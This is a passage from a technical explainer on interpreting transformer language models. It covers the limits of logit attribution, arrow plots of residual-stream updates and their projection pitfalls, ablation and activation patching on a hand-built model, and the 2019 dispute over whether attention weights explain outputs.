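which is 1 when all of u is there and 0 when none is. It stayed close to 1 until the third layer, where six of the eight heads wrote in the opposite direction and together removed about 91% of the vector. To check that those heads were responding to it, Janiak and colleagues subtracted the first head's output from what they read. The ratio after the third layer's attention was then 0.91, compared with 0.12 normally.

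Janiak and colleagues then looked for prompts that would make attribution misleading. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom". The first-layer head had a large attribution in favour of "bottom" over "top". But when they fed that head unrelated text instead, its attribution hardly changed, so the head couldn't have been using the prompt to work out the answer. It writes much the same vector whatever the text is about, and the later heads remove most of it. For the other heads with high attributions, the same replacement made a large difference. The study covered only one head in one small model. Janiak and colleagues recommend testing prompts with different correct answers, since a constant contribution can't favour all of them.

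Newer work suggests that the sign can be misleading too. *Shared relations, specific choices* (2026) compares attribution under a fixed final normalisation with a measure of how changes pass through the running model. The two measures had opposite signs for one feed-forward layer in a Qwen2.5 model and one attention layer in a Llama 3.2 model. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) explains that if a later head cancels the part of an attention head's output that favours the answer, the earlier head's attribution can have the opposite sign to its causal effect.

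The feed-forward network causes a different problem, which already exists in a model with one layer. For the model that Mahajne and Moldwin trained, the logits are

logits = W e + W a + W FFN(e + a) + b

The first two terms come from the embedding and the head output. The third, from the feed-forward network, depends on both and doesn't split between them. We can divide the network's output exactly among its 32 hidden units to see what each unit added, but this doesn't show which part of a unit's input activated it.

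Adding one ReLU unit to the hand-built model shows why. Let the unit compute max(0, z₁ − z₂ − 3) from the two coordinates of z, and add the result to the first coordinate of the stream:

| Input to the unit | Before the ReLU | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding alone, (0, −2.5) | −0.5 | 0 |
| Head output alone, (1.52, 0) | −1.48 | 0 |
| Both | 1.02 | 1.02 |

The unit contributes 4.08 to the difference between 6 and 4, but only when both inputs are present, so there is no natural way to divide the 4.08 between them. The direct attribution of the head output is still 6.08, but removing that output would lower the difference by 10.16 because this would also switch off the unit. A head can also have no direct attribution and matter only because a later feed-forward layer turns its output into something that favours the answer. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval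 Heads* notes that no linear reading of the stream can find such a head.

Mahajne and Moldwin's map of output regions avoids the problem because it already includes the feed-forward network. However, the map gives no separate score for the embedding or the head output. Its arrows show only where the stream was before the addition and where it ended up.

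## Arrow plots of how each layer moves a representation

An arrow plot draws an addition to the residual stream as a movement. A dot marks the vector before the addition, an arrow from the dot shows what the layer adds, and the arrow's tip marks the sum. The background shows the output regions, with one colour for each token.

The background for the hand-built model takes a few lines to work out. At the point (x, y), the logits are −2x − y for 4, 2x − y for 6, 0 for 1 and y for "+". The output regions are therefore:

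- "+" where y is greater than |x|
- 6 where x is positive and y is less than x
- 4 where x is negative and y is less than −x

These three wedges meet at the origin. The "1" has no region, because everywhere except the origin at least one of the other logits is above 0. But the model can give "1" a probability of up to 26%, near the point (0, 0.35). A map of the top token doesn't show this probability or how confident the model is. Mahajne and Moldwin showed both by also drawing a probability map for each token and a map of the entropy, which is high where many tokens are plausible.

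Here are the arrows for all four positions in "4 6 1 +":

| Token | Start | Arrow | End | Region at start | Region at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "4" | (−1, 2) | (−2, 0) | (−3, 2) | "+" | 4 |
| "6" | (1, 2.5) | (−1.52, 0) | (−0.52, 2.5) | "+" | "+" |
| "1" | (0, 1) | (−0.17, 0) | (−0.17, 1) | "+" | "+" |
| "+" | (0, −2.5) | (1.52, 0) | (1.52, −2.5) | boundary of 4 and 6 | 6 |

In the first row, the head moves the "4" out of the region for "+" and into the region for 4, so the model predicts another 4 next. A trace of the final "+" alone would miss this. It isn't an error, because the task has no rule for what follows a digit, but it would count against a hypothesis that the head retrieves an even digit only at a "+". In the trained model, the head instead moves all the digits toward the region for "+".

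Mahajne and Moldwin split their plot of the traced sequence into three panels. The first shows the embeddings as dots over the output regions. The second shows the head outputs as arrows from the origin, which makes them easy to compare. The third starts each arrow at its own embedding, and it is the only panel that shows where each embedding ends up after the addition.

### The background has to match the point

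The regions in those panels are for z, so they already include the effect of the feed-forward network. Plotting h over the same map would count that effect twice, and plotting z over a map of the output head alone would leave it out.

The second mistake can change the answer. Suppose the hand-built model had the extra ReLU unit from earlier, which adds max(0, z₁ − z₂ − 3) to the first coordinate. If z is (−0.5, −4.5), the unit adds 1, so h is (0.5, −4.5) and the model outputs 6. The three wedges are the correct map for h but not for z, which lies in the wedge for 4. On a correct map for z, the boundary between 4 and 6 bends to the left below (0, −3), which puts z on the side of 6.

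An embedding belongs on the map for z because z equals e when the head adds nothing. The colour under the start of an arrow therefore shows the answer the model would give without the head output, and this is exact in a one-layer model.

Mahajne and Moldwin draw values over this map, in the manner of the logit lens, but the values don't belong on it because each is only one part of z. In the hand-built model, a head output of (1, 2) would lie in the region for "+", but adding it to the embedding of the "+" at position 3 would give (1, −0.5), in the region for 6. To read head outputs correctly as arrows from the origin, one would have to shift the background so that the origin has the colour of the embedding, with a separate shift for each token and position.

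In a one-layer model, everything after attention works on each position separately, so a single map is valid for every sequence. In a model with a second attention layer, that layer's effect on the last position depends on the keys and values at earlier positions. A map for the stream after layer 1 is therefore valid only for one input, with the other positions held as they were in that run.

### A long arrow can have little effect

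Consider two vectors that a further layer might add to the final vector of the example:

| Added vector | Length | Sum | Logit of 6 minus logit of 4 | Probability of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | (1.52, −2.5) | 6.08 | 0.9935 |
| (0, −3) | 3 | (1.52, −5.5) | 6.08 | 0.9975 |
| (−1.52, 0) | 1.52 | (0, −2.5) | 0 | 0.4787 |

The difference between the logits of 6 and 4 is 4x, so only horizontal movement affects it. The longer vector leaves it unchanged, and the shorter one reduces it to zero.

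The distance from the end of the arrow to the nearest boundary is a more useful length. The arrow at the final "+" ends 1.52 from the region for 4 and 2.93 from the region for "+", so no addition shorter than 1.52 could change the answer, whatever its direction. In the table above, the arrows at the "6" and at the "+" are almost equally long, but the arrow at the "6" starts far enough from a boundary to stay inside its region.

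Even these distances depend on the choice of coordinates. In a model without normalisation, one could multiply the second coordinate of every vector in the stream by 10 and adjust the matrices so that every logit stays the same. The vector (0, −3) would become (0, −30). The regions would stretch along with the arrows, so each arrow would still start and end in the same regions.

### Hundreds of dimensions on a flat page

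Even GPT-2 Small, one of the smaller models researchers still study, has 768 coordinates in its residual stream, and an arrow plot has to leave out nearly all of them.

A random update gives a sense of how much projecting onto a plane removes. If a vector of length 1 points in a random direction in d dimensions, its squared coordinates add up to 1, so each averages 1/d. Projecting onto a fixed plane keeps two coordinates, so it keeps 2/d of the squared length on average. For d = 768 that is 0.26%, so the arrow on the page is roughly a twentieth of its real length.

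Real updates don't point in random directions, and researchers rarely pick a plane at random. Most use principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on, so a PCA plot usually keeps far more than 0.26%. But *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) warns that such methods optimise for particular statistical features of the data, and that the simple picture they produce can mislead.

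In the hand-built model, for example, the first principal component of the four embeddings in "4 6 1 +" is almost vertical and captures 89% of their variance. The head output at the final "+" is the only movement that decides between 4 and 6, but projecting it onto this component shrinks it from 1.52 to 0.06, because the embeddings vary mostly in a direction unrelated to that choice.

Plotting updates in two dimensions can also distort the angles between them. The updates (1, 0, 10) and (1, 0, −10) point in almost opposite directions in three dimensions, but they are the same arrow on a plot of the first two coordinates.

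Colouring the background is an even bigger problem. Each point of a projected plot stands for infinitely many vectors, which can lead to different answers, so no single colour is right. Colouring a flat slice through the space avoids this, but the colours apply only to vectors in that slice. Another option is to take an axis from the output head instead of from PCA. If the horizontal axis is the row of W for 6 minus the row for 4, horizontal movement is proportional to the change in the logit difference. This is exact for the last addition in a model without a final normalisation.

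Quemy (2026), in *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear*, measured how much reducing the number of dimensions can distort the movement from layer to layer. For each of 25,268 tokens, he averaged the residual stream over every position immediately before that token in a set of Wikipedia articles, which gave each token one path through the 12 layers of Pythia-160M. The residual stream of this model also has 768 coordinates, and he reduced the paths to 16 principal components.

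Those 16 components kept 83% of the variance overall, but 79% in the middle of the network, 52% at the output and only 12% at layer 0. An arrow from layer 0 to layer 1 would thus start at a point that leaves out most of what distinguishes the tokens there, which can't be seen from a single figure for "variance explained".

In the 16 components, the layers seemed to bend the space. A quadratic formula predicted the tokens' movements better than a linear one at all 12 steps. To check whether the bend was real, Quemy replaced every layer with the best linear map in the full space, plus random leftovers from other tokens. In 16 components, the quadratic formula still won at all 12 steps, with 88% of its original margin. Most of the bend therefore came from the shape of the cloud of points and the projection, not from what the layers did. In the full space, only about 3% of the movement of these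 averaged paths was nonlinear. (For individual, unaveraged vectors the median was 17%, so averaging had hidden part of the real nonlinearity as well.)

The same kind of check matters for rotation. Depending on the layer, 4% to 45% of the movement that a quadratic formula could explain was rotational. But a comparison flow that cannot rotate in the full space was still 1% to 23% rotational after the reduction.

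Quemy also found that a shift shared by all tokens made up a median of 76% of each step's squared length. Arrows that look alike may therefore mostly show this shift, and subtracting the average arrow leaves what is specific to a token. He found no sign that tokens flow toward places where many tokens gather. In his test, 48% of tokens moved toward higher density, compared with 49% when he paired each movement with another token's density gradient.

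### A smooth path needs a baseline

Plots of the residual stream across layers often show a smooth curve. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025), for example, passes the residual stream through a network with a two-dimensional bottleneck and reports structured, curving paths that straighten in later layers. Readers may naturally take such a curve as a sign of orderly computation.

Random movement produces smooth curves too. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what PCA does to a path in which every step is random and independent of the last. With many steps and even more dimensions, the position along component k at time t out of n is proportional to

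(1/k) cos(πkt/n)

and the component's share of the variance is

6 / (π²k²)

The first component explains 61% of the variance and the second explains 15%. Plotting them against each other gives a parabola whose turning point is exactly halfway through the walk, because cos 2θ = 2 cos² θ − 1. Other pairs of components give looping figures called Lissajous curves. These results hold even if the walk isn't heading toward any particular point.

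A model with 12 layers takes far fewer steps, but the result hardly changes. Random directions in 768 dimensions are almost at right angles to one another. If 12 updates have equal length and are exactly at right angles, the first two components capture 77% of the variance of the path. Updates with no pattern should therefore produce a plot of one token's path that is smooth, has a clear turning point and keeps about three quarters of the variance.

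Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein studied how a network's weights move during training and found that the path of a large image classifier closely resembled a random walk. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) also applies PCA to changes during training and warns about false turning points of this kind. It treats one trend in its plots as meaningful only because a separate measurement, the model's error on unfamiliar inputs, agreed with it.

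A different remedy is to keep the picture for display and calculate everything in the full space. Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, do this for GPT-2 Small, TinyLlama and Qwen2.5. They average the stream over the tokens of a prompt, r_ℓ after layer ℓ, and measure the length of the whole path and the angle by which it turns at each layer:

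u_ℓ = r_ℓ − r_(ℓ−1)

turning angle = arccos( (u_ℓ · u_(ℓ+1)) / (‖u_ℓ‖ ‖u_(ℓ+1)‖) )

The average turn was about 41 to 48 degrees (0.71 to 0.83 radians) for prompts that called for reasoning or analogy, and about 15 to 18 degrees for prompts that only varied the wording. Pandey and colleagues suggest that the angle reflects how complex the computation is. Independent random steps in so many dimensions would turn by about 90 degrees, so even the reasoning paths are much straighter than a random walk.

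They report that the differences vanished in untrained models and when they shuffled the order of the layers. The untrained model is the more informative control. Shuffling is a weak test of smoothness, since even a random walk looks smoother in its true order than in a shuffled one. A random walk with the same step lengths as the model's would be a better comparison.

Pandey and colleagues fit the projection for their plot to layer 0 only and apply it unchanged to the later layers, so that the paths reflect actual distances. This keeps the axes the same throughout, but it can't preserve distances in directions that later layers use and layer 0 doesn't. Their measurements don't rely on the plot, so this doesn't affect them.

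### Choices made before plotting

Researchers usually process the vectors before projecting them, and each way of doing so removes some information. Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) describe the main methods in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, which plots vectors from GPT-2 and LLaMa run on passages from old books.

The first problem Ning and colleagues faced was that, in the middle layers of both models, the vector at the first position is far longer than any other. In LLaMa this happens when nearly any token in the vocabulary comes first, not only the special marker that normally begins a text. PCA finds the directions of greatest variance, so a few huge vectors can dominate the plot and squash the other points together. Ning and colleagues often left out the first position, which makes the rest visible but removes the position where attention sinks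 usually form. A reader could then easily forget that the other tokens attend to it.

They also rescaled vectors to length 1 because the later layers, whose vectors are longer, would otherwise overpower the earlier ones. Rescaling keeps the vectors' directions but discards their growth, and it distorts the arrows between them. In the hand-built model, the head moves the "+" from (0, −2.5) to (1.52, −2.5). At length 1, these points become (0, −1) and (0.52, −0.85). The arrow between them is (0.52, 0.15), which points slightly upward even though the head moved the "+" only horizontally.

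Averaging is even riskier when checking an algorithm. Ning and colleagues averaged over texts to show the effect of position, or over positions to compare layers and texts, and both are reasonable for those purposes. But a retrieval head adds different vectors for different texts. At the "+", it adds (1.52, 0) in "4 6 1 +" and (−1.52, 0) in "6 4 1 +". These average to zero, so a plot of averages would suggest that the head does nothing at the position where it determines the answer.

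Ning and colleagues also skipped the usual step of subtracting the mean before PCA. This keeps the origin in place, which helps with arrows that start there. But the first component may then mostly show where the whole cloud of points lies rather than how the points differ.

The type of projection also matters. PCA is linear, so the projection of a sum is the sum of the projections, and arrows still join tip to tail. UMAP, a popular alternative that tries to keep neighbouring points together, is not linear, so the same update could appear as different arrows at different starting points. Ning and colleagues used UMAP to look for clusters but went back to PCA for geometric shapes. With both methods, the outputs of attention layers and feed-forward layers occupied separate areas. This suggests that the two kinds of layer write in different directions, but it doesn't show what either computes.

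To study position, they kept six components and plotted all 15 pairs. GPT-2's positions formed a clear pattern in every pair. LLaMa's formed one in the pairs of early components but a shapeless cloud in the later ones, so the first pair alone would not have shown the difference between the models.

### Counting characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) makes convincing use of geometry in a large model by combining plots with interventions. It studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model has to track how many characters the line already contains, although its input is tokens, not characters.

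The researchers stripped the line breaks from prose and rewrapped it to line widths from 15 to 150 characters. For each character count from 1 to 150, they averaged the residual stream after an early layer. Six principal components captured 95% of the variance of these 150 averages. In the space of those components, the averages formed a twisting curve, a little like a helix.

A one-dimensional view would have been misleading. Gurnee and colleagues point out that the model need not store the count along a straight line, even though a linear formula predicted the count from the stream with an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect. They argue that a curve lets the model keep neighbouring counts apart without enormous vectors for the large ones.

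The curve and the 95% would not be strong evidence without the interventions. A random walk through 150 points would also trace a twisting curve, with 91% of its variance in six components, according to Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein's formula.

In the first, Gurnee and colleagues set the part of the stream inside the subspace to zero at one early layer, and compared the damage with that from removing a random subspace of the same size. Removing the counting subspace had a large effect only where the next token was a line break. In the second, they changed the count that the model seemed to perceive. The prompt ended 42 characters into a line, and they replaced the average vector for that count with the average for another count c:

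new vector = old vector − μ_42 + μ_c

They did this in three neighbouring early layers, at the last two tokens, and shifted the count at the second-to-last token to match. Changing only the six dimensions was enough to alter whether the model broke the line, which a random walk would give no reason to expect.

The study also explains where the curve comes from. In the first layer, the average output of each counting head lies almost on a straight line, and only the sum of the heads' outputs is curved, so plots of single heads can mislead. For example, suppose that for a count of n, one head writes (n, 0) up to n = 10 and (10, 0) after that, while a second head writes nothing up to n = 10 and (0, n − 10) after that. Each head's outputs lie on a straight line, but their sum goes right and then turns upward.

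Gurnee and colleagues found the same arrangement in three heads that estimate how many characters are left in the line. One of them gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining, so its output alone doesn't distinguish the two. Each head is sensitive in a different range, and their outputs add up to a two-dimensional curve that separates all the values. Someone who plotted one head at a time would see three nearly straight lines and might conclude that each is a poor copy of the same measurement.

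Near the end of the model, they found something similar to an output region. The number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. A boundary drawn in a three-dimensional projection of averages distinguished the places in real text where a line break was correct with a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This boundary separates cases by the correct answer rather than the model's own answer, so it isn't strictly an output region.

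Gurnee and colleagues made these plots late in the project. They first tried to find the mechanism by probing and patching, without much success, partly because they were looking for the wrong quantities. They made progress only after a sparse dictionary of features suggested what the model was counting, and therefore which averages to plot.

### When everything is visible

Small models can be plotted without projection, but the plots may still not reveal an algorithm. One example is an attention-only transformer with five tokens, three heads and three-dimensional vectors, which has to memorise an arbitrary next token for every pair of input tokens. Normalisation puts the token embeddings on a circle, so each pair of inputs is a point on a square whose opposite edges join. Flat plots can therefore show the attention weights, the head outputs and the final answer for every point.

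Its developer drew all of these and still could not say what algorithm the model runs. The output regions have intricate borders, which come mainly from the attention weights. Different heads don't seem to handle different pairs either. Varying how much each head contributed gave different results for each random seed. Sometimes an answer depended mostly on one head, sometimes on two, and sometimes there was no discernible pattern. This may be because of the task. Unlike plus-last-even, arbitrary pairs have no rule that a model can implement, so there may be nothing to find beyond a tangled lookup table.

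At the other extreme, theory predicts where some models' arrows should go. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on sequences from a process with three hidden states. Each state tends to emit a different token, and at every step the process moves to each of the other two states with probability x. The best way to predict the next token is to track how likely each state is, and these three probabilities can be plotted as a point in a triangle.

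An ideal predictor would update this point one token at a time, each time building on the last estimate. An attention head can't do that, because it adds up separate contributions from all the earlier tokens at once. Piotrowski and colleagues therefore derived the best estimate available under this restriction. It starts from the long-run probabilities of the states and adds one correction for each token seen, as if that token were the only evidence. With every further step into the past, the correction shrinks by the factor

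ζ = 1 − 3x

For x = 0.15, ζ is 0.55, so a token three steps back should count for about a sixth as much as the current one. Attention weights should shrink by a factor of ζ with each step back, whatever the tokens are. After W_O, the value arrows for the same token should all be parallel, and the arrows for the three tokens should point to the three corners of the triangle. The trained model matched these predictions closely, except for the lengths of the first two embeddings.

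Their display is a good model for other arrow plots. For the sequence 0 1 1 2 0, they draw one panel per position and show the weighted values as coloured arrows joined tip to tail. Grey dots mark the sums that every other possible sequence would produce at that position, so the reader can compare the actual sum with the alternatives.

Only part of this was strictly a prediction. Piotrowski and colleagues had already noticed that the attention weights fell by roughly ζ per step, which encouraged them to assume that attention implements the restricted update. The rest of the geometry then followed from the equations. The fit is close when each state emits its own token with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6, and it gets gradually worse outside that range.

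A negative ζ, which occurs when x is above one third, is a more demanding test. The process is then more likely to move to any particular other state than to stay where it is. Evidence for a state now is therefore evidence against it one step later, so the corrections should alternate in sign. A single head can't produce this pattern because attention weights are never negative. According to the theory, the model therefore needs two heads whose values point in opposite directions. Models with one head learned an incomplete version of the geometry and predicted less well, while models with two heads developed the opposing arrows.

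The theory is less specific about the feed-forward network. It predicts that the points should end up at the ideal predictor's estimates after this step, and the final vectors match those estimates well. But Piotrowski and colleagues have no formula for how the network moves the points there. They describe the movement as stretching some parts of the space and compressing others.

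## Testing whether the traced path causes the output

In the trace of "4 6 1 +", the "+" gives 0.879 of its attention to the "6", the "6" contributes +7.03 to the difference between the logits of 6 and 4, and the model answers 6. These figures are correct for that one run. But the claim that the model answered 6 because it attended to the "6" is about other runs, in which the model attended elsewhere or that position held something else, and the trace includes none of them.

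With the hand-built model, a reader can work them out on paper. In a large model, they require an intervention.

In *Understanding Transformers Using A Minimal Example*, Timm (2025) trained a transformer with two layers, two heads per layer and about 10,000 parameters on 19 short sentences about foods and tastes. Given "i like spicy so i like", which was not in the training data, the model correctly predicts "chili". A plot draws a line for every attention weight above a threshold, and the last "like" has strong lines to "spicy" in both layers. Timm calls this focus "crucial for the model's prediction", but reports no intervention to test whether it causes the output.

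Part of the claim is very likely true. In the training sentences of this form, the taste determines the food, so information about "spicy" has to reach the last position, and only attention moves information between positions. But the plot doesn't establish the route. In layer 1, "so" also attends strongly to "spicy", so in layer 2 the last "like" could get the taste from "so" instead. One could test this by hiding "spicy" from the last "like" in both layers. If the model still outputs "chili", the direct connection isn't crucial, even if the plot shows strong lines.

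Mahajne and Moldwin report no interventions either, although the colour under the start of each arrow in their plot already shows what removing the head would do. A more specific test would hide only the 6 at position 4 from the final "+". If their algorithm is right, most of the attention should move to the 4 at position 3, and the answer should become 4. This would take very little work, since the model trains in 10 to 15 minutes on a laptop.

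### Interventions on the hand-built model

The main interventions are ablation, which removes or neutralises part of a model, and activation patching, which copies in a value from another run. The table shows what several such interventions do to "4 6 1 +". It gives only the first coordinate of the head output because the second is always 0.

| Change to the run | Head output | Logit of 6 minus logit of 4 | Answer (probability) |
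|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.52 | 6.08 | 6 (0.9935) |
| Delete the contribution of "6" | −0.24 | −0.95 | 4 (0.69) |
| Mask "6" and renormalise | −1.96 | −7.86 | 4 (0.998) |
| Set the head output to zero | 0 | 0 | 4 and 6 tie (0.479 each) |
| Patch the value at position 1 from "6 4 1 +" | −2.00 | −7.98 | 4 (0.998) |
| Patch the attention weights from "6 4 1 +" | 1.52 | 6.08 | 6 (0.9935) |
| Patch the attention weights from "4 1 6 +" | −0.04 | −0.14 | 4 (0.51) |
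| Patch the whole head output from "4 1 6 +" | 1.93 | 7.71 | 6 (0.998) |

Deleting the contribution of the "6" lowers the logit difference by 7.03, exactly its direct attribution.

Masking the "6" lowers the difference by 13.94, almost twice as much as deleting it does. The mask acts before the softmax, so the remaining weights have to sum to 1 again, and the weight of the "4" rises from 0.119 to 0.982. The "4" now contributes −7.86 instead of −0.95, which accounts for the other 6.90 of the drop. Both numbers are right, but deletion measures what the "6" added to the stream in this run, while masking measures how the head would have behaved if it couldn't attend to the "6". The masking result therefore depends heavily on which other tokens the head could attend to.

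On "6 6 1 +", for example, the second "6" again has 0.879 of the attention, and deleting its contribution lowers the logit difference by the same 7.03. Masking it instead moves the weight to the other "6" and has almost no effect on the output, with the probability of 6 falling from 0.9980 to 0.9979.

### Choosing the contrast

Patching in the value at position 1 from the run on "6 4 1 +" changes the answer to 4. Patching in the attention weights from the same run doesn't change the answer. These two results alone are not enough to conclude that the answer depends only on the values and not on the attention weights.

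Patching the attention weights has no effect here because they are identical in the two runs. Swapping the digits changes what is at position 1, but not which position holds the most recent even digit. A patch can only reveal the effect of something that differs between the runs, so testing the weights requires an input where the head should attend to a different position. In "4 1 6 +", the head puts 0.982 of its weight on position 2. In "4 6 1 +", position 2 holds a "1", whose value is zero. Patching the weights from the first input into the second lowers the probability of 6 from 0.9935 to 0.44, slightly below that of 4.

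Patching the whole head output from "4 1 6 +" leaves the answer at 6, because 6 is the right answer to both inputs and the head's output carries it in both runs. Patching only the attention weights from the same input has a large effect, because it combines the weights from one run with values from the other that don't match them.

Ablation involves a similar choice, because something has to replace the removed part. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes two common options. Zero ablation sets a head's output to zero, and mean ablation sets it to the head's average output over a dataset, which reduces the risk of producing values that never occur in normal use.

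The average depends on the dataset. Over "4 6 1 +" and "6 4 1 +", the head output averages to zero, so both methods give the same result. Over "4 6 1 +" and "4 1 6 +", it averages to 1.72, and replacing the head output with that value would raise the logit difference from 6.08 to 6.90. By that measure the head slightly reduces support for the answer 6, although the model couldn't distinguish 6 from 4 without it. The inputs used for the average therefore need different correct answers.

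### The 2019 dispute over attention weights

In 2019, researchers debated whether attention weights show what caused a model's output, using an older kind of model than the transformer. In most of their experiments, a recurrent network processed a text one word at a time and produced a vector for each word. A single attention step then averaged these vectors for a classifier.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the model's own but left its prediction almost unchanged. They often succeeded. For one negative film review, the original weights suggest that the word "waste" was largely responsible for the prediction. A very different set of weights, which would instead suggest "was", gave effectively the same prediction. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

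They also compared the weights with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the prediction changes when the word is removed. For film reviews, the rank correlation with this measure was only about 0.3. The weights agreed better with importance in simple models without a recurrent network. There were also exceptions among the recurrent models. For example, in hospital notes that the model classified as showing diabetes, changing the weights did change the prediction, probably because a few words determine the classification.

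Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, raised two objections to Jain and Wallace's work. First, attention weights depend on the rest of the model, which computes them with parameters it learned together with everything else. Jain and Wallace had instead set the weights by hand, separately for each text. Second, they argued that "existence does not entail exclusivity", meaning that finding another possible explanation doesn't rule out the first one.

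The hand-built model supports both positions. In "4 6 1 +", the head output would be exactly the same if the "+" gave 0.76 of its attention to the "6", 0.24 to the "1" and none to the "4", so the head output alone doesn't determine the weights. But the model can't produce those weights on this input. Its scores are proportional to the second coordinate of each key, which is 2.5 for the "6", 2 for the "4" and 1 for the "1". Whatever the query is, the score for the "4" is between the other two, so the "4" can't get less weight than both.

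Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether the models needed attention by training versions that gave every word the same weight. On two sets of news articles, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect) hardly changed, falling from 0.964 to 0.960 on one and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the other. Unsurprisingly, the weights in such cases can be rearranged without affecting the prediction. For diabetes, the score fell more, from 0.775 to 0.706.

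In a further test, they gave the trained attention weights to a much simpler model that looked at each word in isolation. On a diabetes task, this model scored 0.753 with the trained weights, 0.404 with equal weights, and 0.503 with weights from a model deliberately trained to attend differently. The trained weights therefore contained information about which words mattered. On an anaemia task, however, the deliberately different weights did just as well as the originals.

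Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, ran a test close to the masking test above. They set the largest attention weight to zero and renormalised the rest, because otherwise the average would shrink toward zero in a way that never occurred in training. For comparison, they did the same with a randomly chosen weight. Across four datasets, neither change altered the decision in 84 to 90% of the test documents. In another 8 to 12%, removing the item with the largest weight altered the decision but removing the random one did not. The reverse was far less common.

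They had expected the top item to matter more often, since these models usually attended to ten or fewer sentences. Part of their explanation is that several sentences can each carry enough evidence for the right category. Likewise, in "6 6 1 +", hiding one "6" leaves the other to take its place. So the top item may still have contributed even if masking it doesn't change the output.

Neither side's numbers apply directly to transformers, which have many heads and layers, but the objections still matter when testing one. Setting a head's attention weights by hand shows how the later computation would use them. Finding out which weights the model would produce requires changing the queries, keys or inputs.

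### Large weights with small effects

*When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (Javadov, 2026) measures routing weights and causal effects in the same 0.6-billion-parameter transformer. Each attention or feed-forward step in this model reads a softmax-weighted mixture of outputs from earlier blocks of layers, rather than a plain sum of everything before it. The weights are over depth rather than token positions, but people may still infer, as they do with attention weights, that a source with a large weight must be important.

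The model had to retrieve values from short lists, such as the colour paired with a given name. Javadov masked one kind of source at a time, renormalised the remaining weights, and measured how far the log-probability of the correct answer dropped across 200 examples.

| Source | Weight in attention steps | Drop when masked there | Weight in feed-forward steps | Drop when masked there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
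| Token embedding | 0.195 | 0.13 | 0.228 | 6.38 |
| Older blocks | 0.368 | 1.89 | 0.083 | −0.19 |
| Previous block | 0.099 | 0.02 | 0.085 | 0.06 |
| Current block | 0.338 | 2.44 | 0.603 | 1.25 |

The source with the largest weight does not have the largest effect in either kind of step. The mismatch is clearest in the feed-forward steps, where the token embedding has less than half the weight of the current block but five times the effect. Nearly all of that effect comes from the first third of the layers. The previous block gets 8 to 10% of the weight and has almost no effect.

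The comparison model is an ordinary transformer that Javadov loaded into the same code with fixed weights that follow a formula and ignore the input. The current block gets 0.840 of the weight in both kinds of step. Masking it worsens performance by 2.64 in the attention steps and 8.82 in the feed-forward steps, so equal weights can have very different effects. Masking it in both at once worsens performance by 8.24, slightly less than masking it in the feed-forward steps alone, so the effects of separate ablations can't simply be added up.

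Park and colleagues' formula for hiding one source helps explain such mismatches. Hiding a source with a large weight has little effect if the other sources supply nearly the same vector. The change may also have little effect on later layers.

Some of the mismatch may come from the measurements. The weights in the table are averaged over correctly answered examples at the final token, while the masking was not restricted to that token. The study covers only one trained model of this kind, which got 54% of the four-choice questions right. Javadov adds that a source with no measurable effect may still carry information that other sources can replace.

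### Patterns that also appear in controls

Even a pattern that looks like a recognisable algorithm may have nothing to do with how a model gets its answer. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) tested this for latent reasoning models in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*. Before answering, these models feed some of their internal vectors back in as extra inputs, called latent thoughts, instead of writing out their intermediate steps as text.

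Earlier researchers had described two such patterns. When a model called Coconut searched for a path through a graph, its latent thoughts seemed to represent several possible paths at once and gradually favour the correct one. When CODI did arithmetic, reading its latent thoughts with the logit lens gave intermediate results of the calculation.

Aswal and colleagues trained versions of Coconut and CODI on GPT-2 small, along with several controls. One control followed the same training stages as Coconut but used learned filler tokens instead of the fed-back vectors. It showed the same gradual narrowing toward the correct path. On arithmetic, its filler positions matched the correct intermediate results more often overall than CODI's latent thoughts did. These patterns can't be evidence for the feedback mechanism because they also occurred without it.

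The researchers then removed the latent thoughts, or the filler tokens, and measured accuracy again:

| Model | Graph task (%) | Thoughts removed | Arithmetic (%) | Thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| Coconut, altered training stages | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Filler-token control | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |

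Coconut does just as well on the graph task without the thoughts that seemed to contain its search, but it loses most of its accuracy on arithmetic when its thoughts are removed. Whether a model needs a type of component can thus depend on the task. A separate model was trained for each of these two tasks.

In the second row, Coconut with altered training stages does arithmetic better without its latent thoughts, even though they affect its output. When Aswal and colleagues ran the model on a different question and patched in all the latent thoughts from the original one, they recovered the original output better than when they patched the other positions. A component can strongly influence the answer and still make it worse on average, so accuracy after an ablation measures whether the component helps rather than whether the model uses it.

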